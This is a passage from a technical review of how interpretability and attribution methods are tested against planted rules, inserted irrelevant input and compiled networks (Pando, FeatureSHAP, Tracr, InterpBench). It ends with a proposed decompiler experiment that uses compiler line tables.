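The method in the last row of the table uses no language model and has no access to the network's internals. It only searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples, yet it came within 2.6 points of RelP without explanations and within 0.2 points with false ones. Some of RelP's benefit may therefore have come from helping GPT-5.1 reach conclusions that the examples alone supported. However, the search had an advantage because it was limited to decision trees and the rule was one.

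Accuracy is also an indirect measure, because the agent has to find the right thresholds as well as the right fields. When Zhong and colleagues scored only the fields the agent named, RelP's advantage was larger. For models without explanations, the F1 score was 78.4 with RelP, 61.6 with no extra information and 68.0 for the vote among trees. On four-field rules, RelP raised the F1 score from 34.0 to 56.7.

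The most direct test compared the methods' scores with the planted rules, without an agent. Scores from RelP and plain gradients separated the fields in the rule from the others with an AUC above 0.79, while sparse autoencoder scores were at chance. In a separate analysis of 80 models, whether a field was in the rule explained a further 56 per cent of the variation in RelP's scores, after allowing for the field's identity and value. For the logit lens, the figure was 2 per cent, and the field's identity alone explained 47 per cent. Its scores mostly reflected which field was being scored, much as an attribution for code might highlight every `call` instruction regardless of the model's task.

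A planted rule also needs checking, because it may test a field that cannot change its answer. Suppose a tree first tests a car's colour and then, in both branches, its price. If black cars get "yes" at any price and white cars get "no" at any price, the answer does not depend on price. A faithful attribution would assign no importance to price, so it would score lower if the reference listed both fields. Zhong and colleagues require each answer to apply to 40 to 60 per cent of inputs, which does not by itself exclude such trees. Changing each field in turn shows which ones can change the answer, and the reference should list only those.

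### Irrelevant material added to the input

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and add something to its input that it should ignore. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* does this to test FeatureSHAP, a version of Shapley values that scores whole sentences or statements instead of tokens. FeatureSHAP removes different combinations of these pieces, runs the model again and measures how similar the new output is to the original.

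The researchers tested two tasks, writing Python code from a description and summarising Python functions. They inserted either a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar, or a piece of another input from the same dataset. They kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same, and recorded the share of attribution that went to the insertion, which should ideally be zero. For comparison, they used random scores and, for pieces of other inputs, scores from GPT-5-mini, which saw the input and output but not the model. The ranges below cover the average shares for four models.

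| Task | Insertion | FeatureSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Nonsense | 0.010–0.029 | – | 0.161–0.180 |
| Writing code | Piece of another description | 0.009–0.025 | 0.014–0.028 | 0.146–0.170 |
| Summarising code | Nonsense | 0.017–0.049 | – | 0.173–0.194 |
| Summarising code | Piece of another function | 0.017–0.035 | 0.022–0.031 | 0.163–0.190 |

FeatureSHAP did far better than random scores, and in at least half the cases it assigned no importance to the irrelevant insertion. Its advantage over GPT-5-mini was small: it gave the insertion a lower average score in only five of eight combinations of task and model. GPT-5-mini could often recognise the insertion from the text alone, so a method can do well on this test with little information about the model it is explaining.

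The selection of cases also favours FeatureSHAP. In an input with six pieces, the insertion is added last in one sixth of the orders that a Shapley value averages over. The researchers kept only inputs for which adding it last had no effect. In the other orders, some of the real input is missing, and the insertion may have an effect. If the instruction to sort a list is missing from the description, for example, the model might well follow an inserted instruction to implement binary search, so a small positive score for the insertion can be correct.

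A low score for irrelevant material also doesn't show whether the rest of the explanation is correct. A method that gave all the credit to the longest sentence would almost never credit the insertion, because the researchers matched its length to the other pieces. They describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. It would also help to insert a requirement that changes the output, such as returning the list in reverse order, and check that it receives a high score.

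### Do built and planted mechanisms resemble learned ones?

One objection to Tracr and InterpBench is that a method may work on a network built from a specification and fail on one that learned the task without one. McCann hand-wrote a specification for the bracket task, using three attention heads and 15 neurons, and compared it with a trained network. In the trained network, ACDC kept six of the eight heads, and every neuron in both layers was active. Testing a method only on the hand-written version would not show whether it can handle evidence spread over so many parts.

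McCann's alternative was to treat the trained network itself as the specification, with a description of what each part does. The weights and the predicted effects of interventions then match by construction, but the specification lacks the independence that makes an external reference useful. The only substantive test within one network compared its output with the exact algorithm's, and the difference was 1.74 times the limit McCann had set in advance.

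Lindner and colleagues claim only that compiled networks set a minimum bar for interpretability methods. Gupta and colleagues go further, arguing that a method that fails on their benchmark will not give faithful results on large language models. This does not quite follow, because training the benchmark's networks to perfection may have created the small gradients that made attribution patching fail. A failure on a small known network is a good reason to distrust a method, but it is worth checking whether the network's construction caused the failure.

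Another objection is that a network may follow the planned rule in an unplanned way. Lindner and colleagues compressed a Tracr network that sorts numbers, penalising differences from the original at each layer. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between the two networks' layers stayed at about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The original had a separate on/off value for each possible target position of a number. The compressed network appeared to store the position as a single quantity instead, so the specification no longer described how it worked.

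McCann's bracket networks show that this can also happen without compression. Four of them had the same input and output weights as the fifth and behaved almost identically to it. Yet the effects of disabling components in the fifth predicted those in the others with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69, even after McCann aligned the networks. These are small networks in a single-author preprint, but it is plausible that researchers could also know from a planted rule which inputs matter without knowing which heads or neurons implement it.

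This is less of a problem for attributions over the input. If the fields in Pando vary independently, a model can't use an irrelevant field in place of a relevant one, and it has to use nearly everything that affects the answer to exceed 95 per cent accuracy. It might still ignore a field that rarely affects the answer. InterpBench is the better test for claims about internal components, because its training controls which components compute the answer.

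Inserted material raises the opposite concern, because text that looks irrelevant may still influence the model. The FeatureSHAP results suggest that it often does. Of 1,140 code-writing tasks, only 54 to 395 remained after the researchers removed those where the insertion changed the output, along with about 13 per cent that had too many pieces. This filter is necessary, but it favours cases where the model is hard to disturb, and those may also be easier to explain.

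An inserted statement can influence a model without changing the text it generates. For example, the statement might lower the probability of the next token from 0.99 to 0.80 and still leave it the most likely choice. FeatureSHAP compares outputs, so it would not detect this change. Integrated gradients explain the score itself, so giving the statement some credit would be correct. A test of gradient methods should therefore require the text to stay the same and the probabilities to stay nearly constant.

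### Combining a planted rule with a line table

None of these studies combines a planted rule with a compiler's line table. The experiment proposed below would do so, using a neural decompiler that reads assembly as text.

The researcher generates C functions with ten lines of the form `send(x + 73);`, each with its own random constant. Calls to an outside function stop the compiler from merging the constants. Each line draws its constant from numbers with a different last digit, such as 3, 13, 23 and so on up to 93 for line 3, so the last digit identifies the line and the constants remain independent. The researcher compiles the functions with debug information, saves the line table and gives the model only the stripped assembly.

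Fine-tuning then teaches the decompiler to write the comment "high" or "low" just before line 3. In half the models, the comment depends on whether the constant on line 3 exceeds 50. In the other half, it depends on the constant on line 7, a planted shortcut comparable to a vulnerability detector's use of function length. The comment must come before line 3 because the model could otherwise read that line's constant from its own output.

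According to the line table, the instructions for line 3 are the right ones in both cases. The planted rule separates methods that this reference alone would confuse:

| What the attribution method does | Highlighted when the rule uses line 3 | Highlighted when the rule uses line 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what the model used | Line 3 | Line 7 |
| Follows relative position | Line 3 | Line 3 |
| Highlights every constant | All ten lines | All ten lines |

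A method that follows position would agree perfectly with the line table in both groups, while a faithful method would agree in one group and disagree in the other.

To check that a model has learned its rule, the researcher can edit a constant in the assembly, for example changing 77 to 27 on line 7. This edit should change the comment only in models whose rule uses line 7. In those models, editing the other constants should leave the comment's probability almost unchanged, which would confirm that those lines are irrelevant. The same edits would reveal a model that had learned something else, such as adding up all ten constants.

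The constants can also be used to check the line table in optimised code. An instruction that contains 73 must come from line 3, whatever line number the compiler gave it. If an attribution highlights that instruction but the table links it to line 4, the table is wrong. Functions with more arithmetic and fewer calls would give the optimiser more freedom to rearrange the code, but the optimiser might then combine some of the constants, making them useless as labels.

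Training about 20 models for each rule, as in Pando, would show how much the results vary between training runs. The two lines should differ from model to model. Because the comment is an artificial output, fine-tuning may add a simple mechanism for it that has little to do with how the model decompiles ordinary code. A method's success on the comment would therefore be weak evidence that it can explain a plus sign or a loop. If a method failed even on the comment, that failure would need a good explanation before anyone trusted the method on ordinary code.
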